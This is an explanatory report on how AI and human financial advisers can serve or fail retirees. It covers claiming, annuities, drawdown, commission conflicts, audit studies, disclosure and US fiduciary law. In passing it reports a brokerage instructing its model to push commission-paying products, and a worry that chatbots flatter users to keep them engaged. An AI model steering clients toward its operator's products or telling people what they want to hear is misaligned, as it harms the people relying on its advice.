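# Aligning AI financial advisers with the interests of retirees

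## Retirement income decisions and the advisers who guide them

Most retired Americans live on Social Security, the federal benefit that workers earn through payroll taxes, and on whatever they have saved. Employer pensions that pay a fixed income for life used to provide more of retirees' income. In 1980, 38 percent of private-sector workers took part in one; by 2023, only 15 percent had access to one, according to the National Institute on Retirement Security (NIRS, 2026). Most of the others have, at best, an account balance that they must turn into an income themselves. People have long asked brokers, insurance agents and financial planners for help with this. Some now ask AI advisers, which are any AI systems that give people advice on their money, from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT to a bank's tool or an agent that can move the money itself. The alignment problem is to make such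 a system work for the person who asks rather than for someone else.

### Three decisions

Paul, 66, and Denise, 64, are an invented couple who have just stopped work. They own their house, spend about $5,000 a month and have $500,000 in retirement accounts. Neither has claimed Social Security yet. If each waited until 67, when people their age qualify for the full benefit, Paul would get $2,600 a month and Denise $1,500.

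A worker can start Social Security benefits at 62 or wait until as late as 70, and each month of waiting raises the monthly payment for life. If Paul claims today, he will get about $2,430 a month; at 70 he would get about $3,220 in today's money. Waiting means giving up some $116,000 in checks, which the larger payments would make up about sixteen years from now, leaving interest and tax aside. The better choice therefore depends on how long he and Denise live, since a surviving spouse keeps the larger of the two benefits. Inflation is less of a concern here than elsewhere in their finances, because benefits rise with consumer prices. They have more reason to worry about politics. Unless Congress acts, Social Security would be able to pay only about 78 percent of scheduled retirement benefits, according to NIRS, and the cut would affect current retirees as well as future ones. Paul has limited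 ways to reverse a claim. He can withdraw his application once, within twelve months, if he repays everything he has received. After 67 he can suspend his payments and earn a higher rate for the months he skips, but this does not erase the reduction for starting early.

Annuitization means handing an insurer part of the savings in exchange for an income that lasts as long as the buyer lives. Paul and Denise would have to decide how much of the $500,000 to hand over, when to do it, and whether the payments should continue in full after the first of them dies. An annuity removes the risk that they outlive the money they put into it, and it protects that part of their income from the stock market. Other risks remain or get worse. Most American annuities pay a fixed number of dollars, and at 3 percent inflation a fixed payment loses about 45 percent of its buying power in twenty years. A couple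 who have annuitized heavily may also lack the cash for a nursing home. More than four in five workers expressed interest in buying a guaranteed monthly income, according to *2026 Retirement Confidence Survey Finds Americans Less Confident About Retirement* (2026), from the Employee Benefit Research Institute (EBRI). Annuitization is the hardest of the three decisions to reverse. State laws give the buyer a short window, often ten to thirty days, to return the contract. After that, buyers of an immediate lifetime income can seldom get their money back, and contracts that do allow it usually carry surrender charges for years.

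Drawdown is the spending of savings during retirement, and the rule that sets the pace. If Paul and Denise both claimed now, they would receive about $3,630 a month and would need roughly $16,500 a year from savings, or 3.3 percent of the balance. If they both wait, they will need $60,000 a year from savings until the first check arrives, so their claiming decision affects how fast they spend their savings. They do not know what their investments will earn, and the order of returns matters as well as the average, because a market fall in the first years would force them to sell more shares at low prices. They also do not know how much they will need. Two in five retirees told EBRI that their overall spending had been higher than expected, and the same share said this about health care costs. The couple can change the pace every year, which makes drawdown the easiest of the three decisions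 to correct. But they cannot recover money they overspent in their sixties, or the healthy years in which they could have enjoyed spending more.

### Why clients cannot easily judge the advice

Most clients need protection because they cannot tell good advice from bad. In *A decade of tracking financial literacy in America*, Yakoboski, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) asked 3,602 adults six questions about retirement basics, including Social Security, lifetime income and life expectancy. The average respondent got two right. In a wider test of financial knowledge, respondents did worst on risk, answering 36 percent of those questions correctly, and baby boomers answered only 39 percent correctly. Knowledge of how to draw down savings looks no better. InvestmentNews' *Most 401(k) savers reach retirement with no plan* (2026) described a survey of more than 2,100 workers with a 401(k), the standard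 employer savings account, in which nearly half could not answer a single question about withdrawals.

Even in hindsight, retirees have trouble judging the advice they received. Suppose an adviser tells Paul to wait until 70, and Paul dies at 71 and Denise soon after. They lost by waiting, but the advice may have been right given what anyone knew at the time. Bad advice can also turn out well by luck. The couple never see how the alternative would have gone, and much of the evidence arrives ten or twenty years later, when the adviser may have retired. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that buyers have to take its quality on trust even after using it.

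Clients have little basis for judging a retirement forecast, as one case shows. In *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed* (InvestmentNews, 2026), Dannell Stuart, president of the Californian advisory firm Mission Wealth, describes clients who asked an AI tool whether they could retire. The tool produced a favorable Monte Carlo estimate (the share of many randomly generated futures in which the money lasts). The firm's adviser put the same information through planning software and found that the money would run out. Stuart presents this as an AI error, and it may well be one. But Mission Wealth sells advice that competes with such tools, Stuart did not give the assumptions behind either forecast, and a client cannot test either one except by living through retirement.

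All this leaves room for an adviser to serve someone else. A fund that costs 1 percent a year more than a comparable one would take $5,000 a year from Paul and Denise. They would hardly notice, because their portfolio may well rise or fall by $50,000 in an ordinary year. An adviser who gets a share of the $5,000 could recommend the fund for a decade and still keep them satisfied. Clients also can't judge advice by how it is delivered, since plenty of salespeople sound just as pleasant and convincing when their advice is bad. Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, reports Lo's complaint that AI models likewise deliver good and bad advice with "the same pleasant and convincing affect."

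### Who gives the advice

A broker or insurance agent sells products and usually earns a commission on the sale. A fee-paid adviser charges the client directly, by the hour, at a flat rate or, very often, as a yearly percentage of the savings the adviser manages, called an asset-based fee. The law holds them to different duties, and they can also have opposite incentives. If Paul and Denise put $200,000 into an annuity, the agent earns a commission, while an adviser with an asset-based fee has $200,000 less to charge it on.

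In a 2026 survey by the asset manager Schroders, 68 percent of retirees had no financial adviser, and 69 percent were at least slightly concerned about not knowing how best to draw an income (reported in *Most retirees worry about savings*, Journal of Accountancy). *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the research on human advisers as showing that they are often costly, can give low-quality advice, and have problems with conflicts of interest and misconduct.

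Automated advice began with the robo-adviser, a service that uses fixed rules to turn answers to a short questionnaire into a managed portfolio. It can keep the couple's savings in a sensible mix of funds, but it is poorly suited to discussing Paul's heart condition and what it implies for claiming. A general chatbot can discuss that at any hour, at little or no cost. It runs on a language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. Choukhmane and colleagues point out that developers optimize robo-advisers to improve household financial decisions but do not do the same for general models.

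Financial firms also run their own language models, giving them instructions and access to client records. Some of these tools talk to customers, and others assist human advisers. Staff at Mission Wealth, for example, use a business version of ChatGPT to read clients' statements and analyze their portfolios, so a couple who choose a human adviser may still be getting advice that comes partly from AI. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) found that only 7 percent of Americans said they had encountered AI in investment advice from a financial company, but it adds that people probably encounter AI more often than they realize.

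An AI agent can act as well as talk. It could file Paul's claim, sell the funds and buy the annuity. The couple would have to carry out a chatbot's recommendation themselves, so they may reconsider a bad one first. An agent can complete the irreversible step itself. Lo told Woods in June 2026 that delegating financial decisions to agents would be "a bad mistake at this time," though he expects people to do it eventually. The public seems to share his caution. When Consumer Reports described five possible uses of agents, between 56 and 74 percent of respondents said they would be uncomfortable with each one.

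### What alignment means for a retired client

An AI adviser is aligned with Paul and Denise if its advice and actions serve their considered interests rather than those of its operator or anyone selling to them. Considered interests are the ones the couple would stand by once they understood their options. Suppose Paul says he wants to claim Social Security now, before it runs out of money. A system built to please him would agree and help with the form. An aligned one would explain that the projected shortfall is a little over a fifth of benefits, that claiming early would not exempt him from a cut, and that his choice also affects Denise's income if she outlives him. If he still wants to claim, because his health is poor or he would rather have the money now, the system should help him do it, even if another choice would bring the couple more over their lifetimes.

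The most obvious way an adviser can fail a client is through a conflict of interest, where the adviser or its firm gains from advice that is worse for the client. Woods reports Lo's example of a brokerage that instructs its model to favor products that pay commissions. Lo's research group is trying to build a model that always puts the client first. The group plans to train it on American laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics so that it learns from past abuses.

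A system with nothing to sell can still serve a retiree badly. Choukhmane and colleagues had 1,000 American adults write requests for money advice, submitted them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and simulated lifetimes of following the answers. They compared the results with a life-cycle model, an economic model of how a person should save, invest and spend under uncertainty. Most of the advice held up, such as building a cash buffer, owning diversified stock funds and holding less in stocks after 45, but it had retirees spend too little of their savings. Results were similar with a Google model and a newer OpenAI model. Commissions do not explain the underspending, so banning them would not fix it, and Paul and Denise would still live more frugally than they needed to.

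### How many people ask AI about money

The five surveys in the table below give figures from 7 to 55 percent. *The Early Adopters*, by Walster and Waters for the nonprofit Financial Health Network, gives the lowest figure, and TD Bank (2026) gives the highest. Gallup's poll with the financial firm Edward Jones, which Kemp presented in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, and the survey by Yakoboski and colleagues both fall between them. JD Power's *As More U.S. Consumers Struggle with Rising Prices* gives a figure close to TD Bank's.

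| Survey | Date | What respondents said they had done | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walster and Waters | 2025 | Used a generative AI chatbot for financial advice | 7% |
| Kemp (Gallup) | Spring 2026 | Sought financial guidance from AI in the past year | 18% of those who sought any guidance |
| Yakoboski and colleagues | January 2026 | Ever used an AI tool for information on a personal finance topic | 19% |
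| JD Power | July 2025 | Used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the past three months | 51% |
| TD Bank | February 2026 | Use AI to aid financial management decisions | 55% |

Gallup's 18 percent is a share of the three quarters of American adults who had looked for guidance anywhere, so it represents 13 or 14 percent of all adults. It is often misreported as a share of all adults, for example in InvestmentNews.

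Differences in wording explain much of the remaining gap. "Advice or information" includes asking a chatbot what a credit score is, and credit scores and cards were the second most common topic among JD Power's respondents. "Aid financial management decisions" might include a spending alert in a banking app. Frequency of use also matters, since only 4 percent of adults told Yakoboski and colleagues that they use AI at least monthly to help manage their money.

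The choice of respondents probably matters as much. Gallup interviewed 5,075 adults from a panel designed to represent the population, as Morga (2026) noted in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*. TD's respondents had signed up to take online surveys, and such people are probably more willing than most to try AI. The most extreme result came from a survey for the comparison site BestMoney on Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies. In that survey, 79 percent got financial advice from AI some or most of the time, according to PLANADVISER's *Nearly Half of Adults Praise ‘Superior’ AI Finance Information*. TD also reported a rise from 10 percent to 55 percent in one year, but some of that rise may reflect a change of method, because the polling firm Ipsos ran the earlier survey, for TD Bank's *AI Insights Report*, and a different company ran the later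 one.

Estimates for older people vary even more. Walster and Waters found that 1 percent of people 65 and over had used a chatbot for financial advice, while TD Bank reports that 30 percent of baby boomers use AI in their financial decisions. TD Bank's figure is hard to believe if it refers to chatbots, because Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that only 23 percent of people 65 and over use chatbots for anything, up from 12 percent in 2024. Gallup's figure of 7 percent of boomers who sought guidance, or about 5 percent of all boomers, is the most credible of the three for the generation now retiring.

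Even so, it probably understates how many older people take in AI advice. Of the people Gallup surveyed who sought guidance, 73 percent did their own research on the internet, where search engines now place AI-written summaries above the results. Among people 65 and over, 38 percent told Pew Research Center that they read these summaries, and another 14 percent were not sure. A retiree who looks up the best age to claim and reads only the summary has taken advice from an AI system, but may not report it in a poll.

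In *Retirement Savers and AI Advice*, Ortiz analyzed a 2024 national survey in which about one in five people were interested in financial advice from AI. Among people with retirement accounts, interest was higher in those who had heavy debts, had experienced fraud, or missed basic questions on inflation, compound interest and diversification.

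## How the way advisers are paid changes their advice

One way to model how pay can change advice is to suppose that an adviser recommends the option with the highest V + wC. V is the option's value to the client in dollars, C is what the adviser earns from it, and w is how much the adviser values a dollar of pay relative to a dollar of benefit to the client. An adviser with a w of 0 ignores pay, and one with a w of 1 values the two equally.

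Suppose an insurance agent can sell a client either of two $100,000 annuities. The first pays him a 2 percent commission, or $2,000, and the second pays 7 percent, or $7,000, but the first would be worth $3,000 more to the client over the years. Let w be the weight he gives a dollar of his own relative to a dollar of hers. Recommending the second annuity earns him an extra $5,000 and costs her $3,000, so he will recommend it if 5,000w is greater than 3,000, or w is above 0.6. In general, he recommends the worse product when w exceeds the client's loss divided by his own gain. If the second annuity were only $500 worse for her, a w just above 0.1 would be enough, even though an agent with that w cares almost ten times as much about her dollar as about his own. Fairly decent people will therefore give slightly bad advice when the gap in pay is wide. If both annuities paid the same commission,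 no positive w would lead him to recommend the worse one.

Clients cannot observe w, which depends on the adviser's conscience, his firm's sales targets, and what he would lose if caught. A firm that runs an AI adviser could in effect set w itself, through its instructions to the system, and apply it to every client. The formula also assumes that the adviser knows V and that the client buys whatever the adviser recommends. Research on human advisers gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

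### Fees without commissions

An asset-based fee removes the most obvious problem, that the adviser earns more from some products than from others, and gives him a small stake in the account's growth. But he loses income whenever money leaves the account, and two of the main retirement decisions, delaying Social Security and buying an annuity, can require large withdrawals. A client with $600,000 pays $6,000 a year at a 1 percent fee. If she spends $150,000 of her savings to delay claiming Social Security, the fee falls by $1,500 a year. If she buys a $200,000 annuity, it falls by $2,000 a year, or $30,000 over fifteen years, ignoring investment growth. If the annuity is worth $10,000 to her, an adviser who expects to keep her for those fifteen years will steer her away from it at any w above one third.

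The adviser loses somewhat less from delayed claiming than it seems, because the retiree withdraws less once her larger checks begin, and he recovers part of the fee. But his income still falls first. He has similar reasons to discourage her from paying off a mortgage, helping her children, or spending more. A cautious spending plan does not prove a conflict of interest, since the GPT-5.2 advice that Choukhmane and colleagues simulated also had retirees underspend, with no fee at stake.

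| How the adviser charges | Client spends $150,000 to delay claiming | Client buys a $200,000 annuity | Other ways to earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% commission | Less money left to put into products | Gains $14,000 once | Replace old products with new ones |
| 1% of assets a year | Loses $1,500 a year | Loses $2,000 a year | Bring in more of the client's savings |
| Hourly | No direct effect | No direct effect | Take longer |
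| Flat fee for a plan | No direct effect | No direct effect | Work fast and reuse old plans |
| Subscription | No direct effect | No effect unless the client then cancels | Keep the client subscribed |

For the decisions in the table, hourly, flat and subscription fees create weaker conflicts of interest than commissions or asset-based fees, but they have drawbacks. A client who pays by the hour may hesitate to call when the market falls, when she most needs to talk to someone. A flat fee makes the bill predictable but gives the adviser a reason to hurry. A subscription encourages the client to call but gives the adviser a reason to avoid unwelcome advice and to keep her finances complicated enough that she needs him. These fees can also look expensive because the client pays them directly, while a commission is included in the price of the product and she may never see it.

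Subscriptions matter for AI because chatbot companies sell them too. Choukhmane and colleagues raise the worry that language models might tell people what they want to hear to keep them engaged. In their simulations, the advice was mostly standard, but it changed with what people asked and how they described themselves.

### What advisers told trained shoppers

To test whether pay changes advice, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, created cases in which the best advice for the client differed from the advice that paid the adviser most. They sent trained shoppers with different portfolios to American financial advisers. Some portfolios chased recent high returns, a mistake that suited the advisers' financial interests. Others held the stock of the shopper's employer or a diversified mix of index funds with very low fees, neither of which earned an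 adviser much. The advisers encouraged return chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the shopper already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio.

That last result is the most damaging, because a change would have done little for these shoppers but could have earned the advisers fees. The audit recorded recommendations to new clients, though, so it doesn't measure how much money real clients lost by following them. It also doesn't cover claiming or annuities.

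*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) calculates how much bad advice can cost people buying life insurance in India. Agents there sell term policies, which pay only if the buyer dies within a set period, and whole life or endowment policies, which also build up savings. One endowment policy cost 25,186 rupees a year for sixteen years and provided a base cover of 500,000 rupees. A 35-year-old man could instead buy a 25-year term policy with the same base cover for 2,767 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates. He would have at least as much cover every year and end up with 50 percent more money.

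The agents had a financial incentive not to mention this. At one bank that sold policies for a private insurer, first-year commissions could reach 35 percent of the premium on whole life policies and 25 percent on term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees on the endowment premium above and about 700 on the term premium.

Trained shoppers followed memorized scripts and were not told what the study was testing. When term insurance suited the shopper best, 5 percent of agents recommended term alone and 74 percent recommended whole life alone. Some agents invented reasons, such as "term insurance is not for women."

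Anagol and colleagues also randomly varied what the shoppers needed and what they said they had heard. Agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include a term policy in their recommendation when the shopper stated a need for cheap cover, and 10 points more likely when the shopper said they had heard that term insurance might be a good product. The agents thus gave hearsay about as much weight as the customer's needs, even when correcting a mistaken customer would have earned them a higher commission. To account for this, the formula should multiply C by the chance of a sale, because an agent earns nothing unless the customer buys, and agreeing with people probably sells better than correcting them.

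Competition improved the advice a little. When shoppers needed term insurance but leaned toward whole life, agents were about 10 percent more likely to include term if the shopper mentioned having talked to another agent. Shoppers who sounded knowledgeable also got somewhat better advice, although the statistical evidence for this is weak. In both cases, the agents mostly added a term policy to the whole life policy instead of replacing it. Schoar, one of the researchers behind the American audit, worries that competition may even hurt honest advisers. In a statement published by Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, she argues that less scrupulous rivals can lure poorly informed clients with exaggerated claims.

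The Indian figures should not be applied directly to American retirees, because each Indian agent sold for a single insurer at the time and few American products are so clearly worse than their alternatives. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines the same question for American annuities.

### Advisers who believe their own bad advice

Some of the Indian agents may not have known that their advice was bad. Their official study guide presented whole life insurance as a product that buyers could not replicate. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) also surveyed agents for the published version of their paper, and they attribute the poor advice to limited product knowledge as well as commissions.

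The main evidence that advisers give poor advice out of mistaken belief comes from Canada. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) compared how advisers invested their clients' money with how they invested their own. The data covered 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients at two large firms from 1999 to 2013, according to CXO Advisory's *Ask for Advisor's Personal Investing Performance?*, which summarizes a 2017 draft. The advisers typically made the same mistakes with their own savings as with their clients' money. They traded often, chased returns, diversified too little and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues put both groups' net returns at about −3 percent a year, apparently measured against market benchmarks. Before fees, CXO Advisory reports, the clients roughly matched their benchmarks and the advisers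 did slightly worse.

The advisers kept investing in the same way after they left the industry, when they had no more clients to persuade. This suggests that they didn't hold these portfolios only to look sincere, and that bad advice is not always a sales tactic. An adviser with a w of 0 and a wrong estimate of V will sincerely recommend the wrong fund, and a fixed salary would not change that.

In an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) reported that advisers in Canada still sometimes made trades that served only themselves, though beliefs explained most of the differences in what advisers earned. Pay may also shape those beliefs. A firm that profits from expensive funds has a reason to hire people who like them and to teach newcomers to do the same, and comparing advisers' own investments with their clients' would not reveal this. That comparison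 is impossible for an AI adviser, which has no savings of its own. If it favors an expensive fund, the cause could be an instruction from its operator or something in its training text, and the client would see the same answer either way.

### Whether conflicted advice beats none

Bad advice harms a client only if she would have done better without it. Researchers seldom know what she would have done, because people who hire advisers differ from people who manage on their own. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, addressed this problem by studying a change in a retirement plan at Oregon's public universities. Until October 2007, new members could choose a provider whose brokers met them in person, and about a third chose it. In November 2007, the plan replaced this option for new members with a provider that put people by default into a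 target-date fund, which holds a mix of investments and adjusts the mix as retirement approaches.

Chalmers and Reuter found that employees who chose a broker tended to be younger, less well paid and less educated. They then looked at what similar people did once brokers were no longer available. Of the quarter of newcomers most likely to want a broker, 47.5 percent invested in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7 percent of the quarter least likely to. So a target-date fund was the realistic alternative for many of the brokers' clients.

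Compared with that alternative, the brokers' clients earned significantly less after fees, and less for the risk they took. In an earlier draft, Chalmers and Reuter (2018) attributed about half of the shortfall in risk-adjusted returns to broker fees, which averaged 0.90 percent a year. The target-date funds in the comparison were fairly expensive, so cheaper ones might have made the brokers look worse. Pay also seems to have influenced which funds clients bought. In another draft of the study, Chalmers and Reuter (2012) found that clients put more of their contributions into funds that paid their brokers more.

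The brokers look better in the years before target-date funds arrived. The default at the plan's main low-cost provider was then a money market fund, which is close to cash. Among employees likely to want a broker, those who had one took more market risk than similar employees without one. When the stock market rose or fell by 10 percent, the portfolios of those with brokers moved by about two percentage points more. This fits a theory by the economists Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, who compare trusted advisers to doctors. An adviser makes a nervous client comfortable enough to own stocks, they argue, and takes part of her gains as his fee.

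Suppose a client keeps $200,000 in cash. An adviser persuades her to move half of it into stocks that return four percentage points more in an average year, and charges her 1 percent of the whole $200,000. The stocks add $4,000 a year on average and the fee is $2,000, so she comes out $2,000 ahead but takes more risk. A cheaper adviser would have left her better off. If she would otherwise have put the money into a good target-date fund, she gets very little for the $2,000 fee.

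The Oregon results cover people who were still working. The university set and paid their contributions, so the brokers had little room to get clients to save more, and Chalmers and Reuter found only modest evidence that they did. Of the brokers' clients, 3.3 percent opened an additional retirement account, compared with 1.8 percent of members at the main low-cost provider. The study did not test advice on claiming or drawdown, and its comparison of employees who joined just before and just after the change uses only one year of returns, 2009. A target-date fund can serve as a default investment, but retirees have no similar default for claiming, annuities and spending, so they may have more to gain even from a flawed adviser.

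Reassurance has some value too. In a 2012 survey of the Oregon plan's members, Chalmers and Reuter found that brokers gave their clients "peace of mind." A client who stays calm may avoid selling everything after a crash, and she may reasonably pay for comfort even if her returns do not improve. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that robo-advisers may have spread slowly partly because they lack the emotional support people value in a human adviser.

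Chatbots can at least recommend that people invest, and in simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, almost everyone who followed GPT-5.2's advice ended up owning stocks. But the simulated clients did as they were told, and real ones may need someone to press them to act. The journalist Burton Hendrick made a similar point about American life insurance in 1906, in a passage that Anagol and colleagues quote: "Men do not insure of their own free will." If chatbots do get people to invest, conflicted human advisers will be harder to defend, because the alternative to using one will no longer be holding cash.

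### Why disclosure can fail

Regulators often respond to conflicts of interest by making advisers disclose them. Clients lack this information. Chalmers and Reuter found that only 23.1 percent of the Oregon members who still invested through the brokers in 2012 agreed that they understood how much their adviser earned from their account.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can do harm. In their laboratory experiments, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had a better look at it. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Anagol and colleagues write that the advisers took advantage of the greater trust that disclosure created.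 The advisers may also have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning.

Suppose a salesman would normally overstate the value of an annuity by $3,000, and his client would believe him. After disclosing his commission, he overstates it by $6,000, and she discounts his figure by $2,000. She now overvalues the annuity by $4,000 instead of $3,000, so the disclosure has left her worse informed. A label that marks a chatbot's answer as sponsored could fail in the same way.

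A task involving coins in a jar is very different from planning for retirement, and later work on disclosure gives a more mixed picture. Anagol and colleagues report that disclosure did not change what buyers did in an insurance experiment with large stakes, run by De Meza and colleagues. *Misselling through Agents*, a theoretical paper, gives a reason why disclosure might still help. If customers can see that a firm gives its agents weaker incentives to sell, they can infer that its standards are higher and will pay more for its products, so the firm has a reason to weaken those incentives. This works only if customers notice and understand how agents are paid, which few of the Oregon clients seem to have done.

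Anagol and colleagues studied commission disclosure outside the laboratory, in India. From July 1, 2010, the country's insurance regulator made agents disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, which invest customers' savings in the stock market. Agents already had to disclose total charges, so customers newly learned only how much of those charges went to the agent. The researchers sent shoppers to ask about these policies before and after the change. Agents recommended them in 80 to 90 percent of visits before the rule took effect and in 40 to 65 percent immediately afterward. A drop of about 19 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for the somewhat different mix of agents the shoppers met after the change.

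The agents switched to recommending ordinary whole life policies, which also paid high commissions and which the rule did not cover. They were no more likely to recommend term insurance. A rule that covered every competing product would have prevented this switch, though the Indian evidence does not show whether the agents would then have given good advice.

Disclosing clients' costs may help them more than disclosing the adviser's motives. Anagol and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertrand and Morse in which people took out fewer payday loans after seeing how the fees add up over time. But in another experiment they cite, by Choi and colleagues, even Harvard staff and Wharton MBA students improved their choices only slightly when given a sheet that clearly set out the fees of several index funds.

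## Fiduciary duties, best-interest rules and commission bans

Disclosure leaves clients to protect themselves. Lawmakers can go further by requiring advisers to put the client first, or by banning the payments that tempt them not to. The United States has mostly relied on legal duties, while Britain banned commissions on most investment advice at the end of 2012.

### Who owes what in the United States

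A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. A best-interest rule is less demanding than a fiduciary duty but stricter than the older suitability standard, which requires that a recommendation fit the client. Four sets of rules matter for Paul and Denise. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the Investment Advisers Act and wrote Regulation Best Interest. States set their own annuity rules, nearly all based on a model from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The Department of Labor interprets the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which covers workplace plans and, through matching tax rules, individual retirement accounts (IRAs).

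| Rules | Who must follow them | What they owe the client | Commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment Advisers Act, 1940 | Firms in the business of advising on securities for pay, including robo-advisers | Fiduciary duty, usually for as long as the relationship lasts | Possible with disclosure and consent, but most charge fees |
| Regulation Best Interest, 2019 | Brokers who recommend securities to ordinary customers | The customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation | Allowed, except for some sales contests and quotas |
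| State annuity rules, NAIC model of 2020 | Insurance agents who recommend annuities | The customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation | Allowed |
| ERISA, 1974 | People who run workplace plans, and advisers who pass a five-part test | Fiduciary duty, with strict standards of prudence and loyalty | Banned if they vary with the advice, unless an exemption applies |

The duty depends more on the product and the adviser's license than on what the client has at stake. A variable annuity, whose value depends on investment funds that the buyer picks, is a security, so a broker who recommends one must follow Regulation Best Interest. Most sales of plain fixed annuities are subject only to the state rules, because those annuities are not securities. Someone who advised only on when to claim Social Security would generally fall outside all four sets of rules.

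One person can owe the same client different duties for different services. About half of American brokers are also registered as investment advisers, according to Egan and colleagues. Such a person is a fiduciary when managing Paul's portfolio but has a lesser duty when selling him an annuity as a broker.

Best-interest rules do little to narrow the gap between what agents earn on different products. Under the NAIC model, agents may not put their own financial interest ahead of the customer's, but commissions don't count as a material conflict of interest. The agent in the earlier annuity example would have to justify his choice, but he would still earn $5,000 more by selling the worse product. Neither the NAIC model nor Regulation Best Interest gives clients a new right to sue, so enforcement falls mainly to regulators.

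### The five-part test applied to a rollover

ERISA's test matters most when people take their savings out of a workplace plan. Suppose Paul has $300,000 in his former employer's 401(k). An insurance agent he has just met recommends that he roll it over into an IRA and buy a variable annuity that pays the agent a 7 percent commission, or $21,000. If the agent were an ERISA fiduciary, he could accept the commission only by meeting the conditions of an exemption. He is a fiduciary only if he meets all five parts of a test that dates from 1975 (Proskauer, 2026).

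1. **Advice about investments.** The agent must give advice on the value of securities or other property, or recommend buying or selling them. Naming an annuity seems to qualify. But a 2005 letter from the Labor Department, known as the Deseret opinion, treats advice to roll money over as generally outside the test. Jason Berkowitz of the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, says this holds even if the adviser also recommends what to do with the money, according to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026).
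2. **A regular basis.** The agent has advised Paul once, so he fails here whatever the answer on the other parts.
3. **A mutual agreement or understanding.** Paul may believe they have one, while the agent's paperwork probably denies it.
4. **A primary basis for decisions.** They must both understand that the advice will be a main ground for Paul's choice. It need not be the only one.
5. **Individual advice.** The agent has asked about Paul's age, health and income, so his advice almost certainly qualifies.

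The agent can therefore guide the largest transaction of Paul's retirement without owing him a duty under ERISA. If the agent then reviews the annuity with Paul every quarter, he may become a fiduciary for that later advice, but Paul will already have moved the $300,000. For one-time recommendations like this, the government now defers to rules such as Regulation Best Interest, according to Simpson Thacher's *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026).

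### The same test applied to a chatbot

If Paul asks a general chatbot instead, any duty would fall on the company that runs it, because software is not a legal person. ERISA also treats an adviser as a fiduciary only if it receives a fee or other compensation, directly or indirectly. A court would have to decide whether a subscription counts, since it pays for recipes and travel plans as well as investment advice.

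If the chatbot tells Paul to sell his old employer's stock and buy a particular index fund, it has probably given investment advice. Explaining how rollovers work is different. A 1996 Department of Labor bulletin excludes several kinds of investment education, including some interactive planning tools, from the definition of advice. Answering a question about claiming Social Security would not count either, because the benefits are not an investment that Paul can buy or sell.

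The chatbot is more likely than the insurance agent to meet the regular-basis requirement, because Paul can consult it every week and it may remember what he told it before. It can also give individualized advice. Vereckey, in *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*, reports Andrew Lo's view that GPT-5.2 is close to personalizing financial advice properly, if not already doing so.

The case would probably fail the mutual agreement requirement. AI companies' terms of use typically warn customers not to treat answers as professional advice, and Paul's private decision to rely on the chatbot does not create an understanding with the company. These facts also make it hard to show that both sides saw the advice as a primary basis for his decisions. But a disclaimer may not be decisive. October Three's *Texas District Court Vacates DOL Fiduciary Rule* describes a ruling that the law allows regulators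 to judge these two requirements by the facts and circumstances. A company that sold its chatbot as a personal retirement adviser would have more trouble denying an agreement. A plan provider that gave its members continuing, personal investment advice through an AI adviser might meet the whole test.

### How the 1975 test came back

The Labor Department wrote the test before 401(k) plans existed, when few workers had to invest their own pensions. It proposed a broader definition in 2010 but withdrew it the next year. In 2016 it issued a rule that would have covered rollover advice like Paul's, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down in 2018.

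The first Trump administration kept the old test but issued an exemption in 2020 that lets fiduciaries accept commissions under certain conditions. Alongside the exemption, it reinterpreted "regular basis" so that a rollover recommendation could count if it began a continuing relationship. Courts rejected that reading as inconsistent with the department's regulation, according to Groom Law Group (2026).

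The Biden administration tried again with a broader rule in April 2024, but two federal courts in Texas blocked it before it took effect. The Department of Labor stopped defending it in late 2025, as Haynes Boone's *DOL To End Its Defense of the 2024 Retirement Security Fiduciary Rule* (2025) reported. The courts vacated the rule on March 12 and March 17, 2026, and the department restored the 1975 test on March 18. The Department of Labor (2026) said it had no current plans to write another rule. In April, it also agreed to reinstate the Deseret opinion.

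Supporters of a broader rule want ERISA's standards to apply when people move their savings from a 401(k) into an IRA or annuity. Tim Hauser, who spent nearly 35 years at the Labor Department, told Bloomberg Government that 1975, when the department issued the narrower rule, was "a hugely different world." He said insurance agents should not be able to present themselves as investment professionals and escape ERISA's obligations.

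Opponents say that many sales involve no relationship of trust and confidence, and the department currently agrees. The legal scholar Arthur Laby replies that investors reasonably expect brokers who give advice to act as fiduciaries. Opponents also argue that existing rules protect customers. That argument is weak when it comes to pay, because those rules still allow large differences in commissions.

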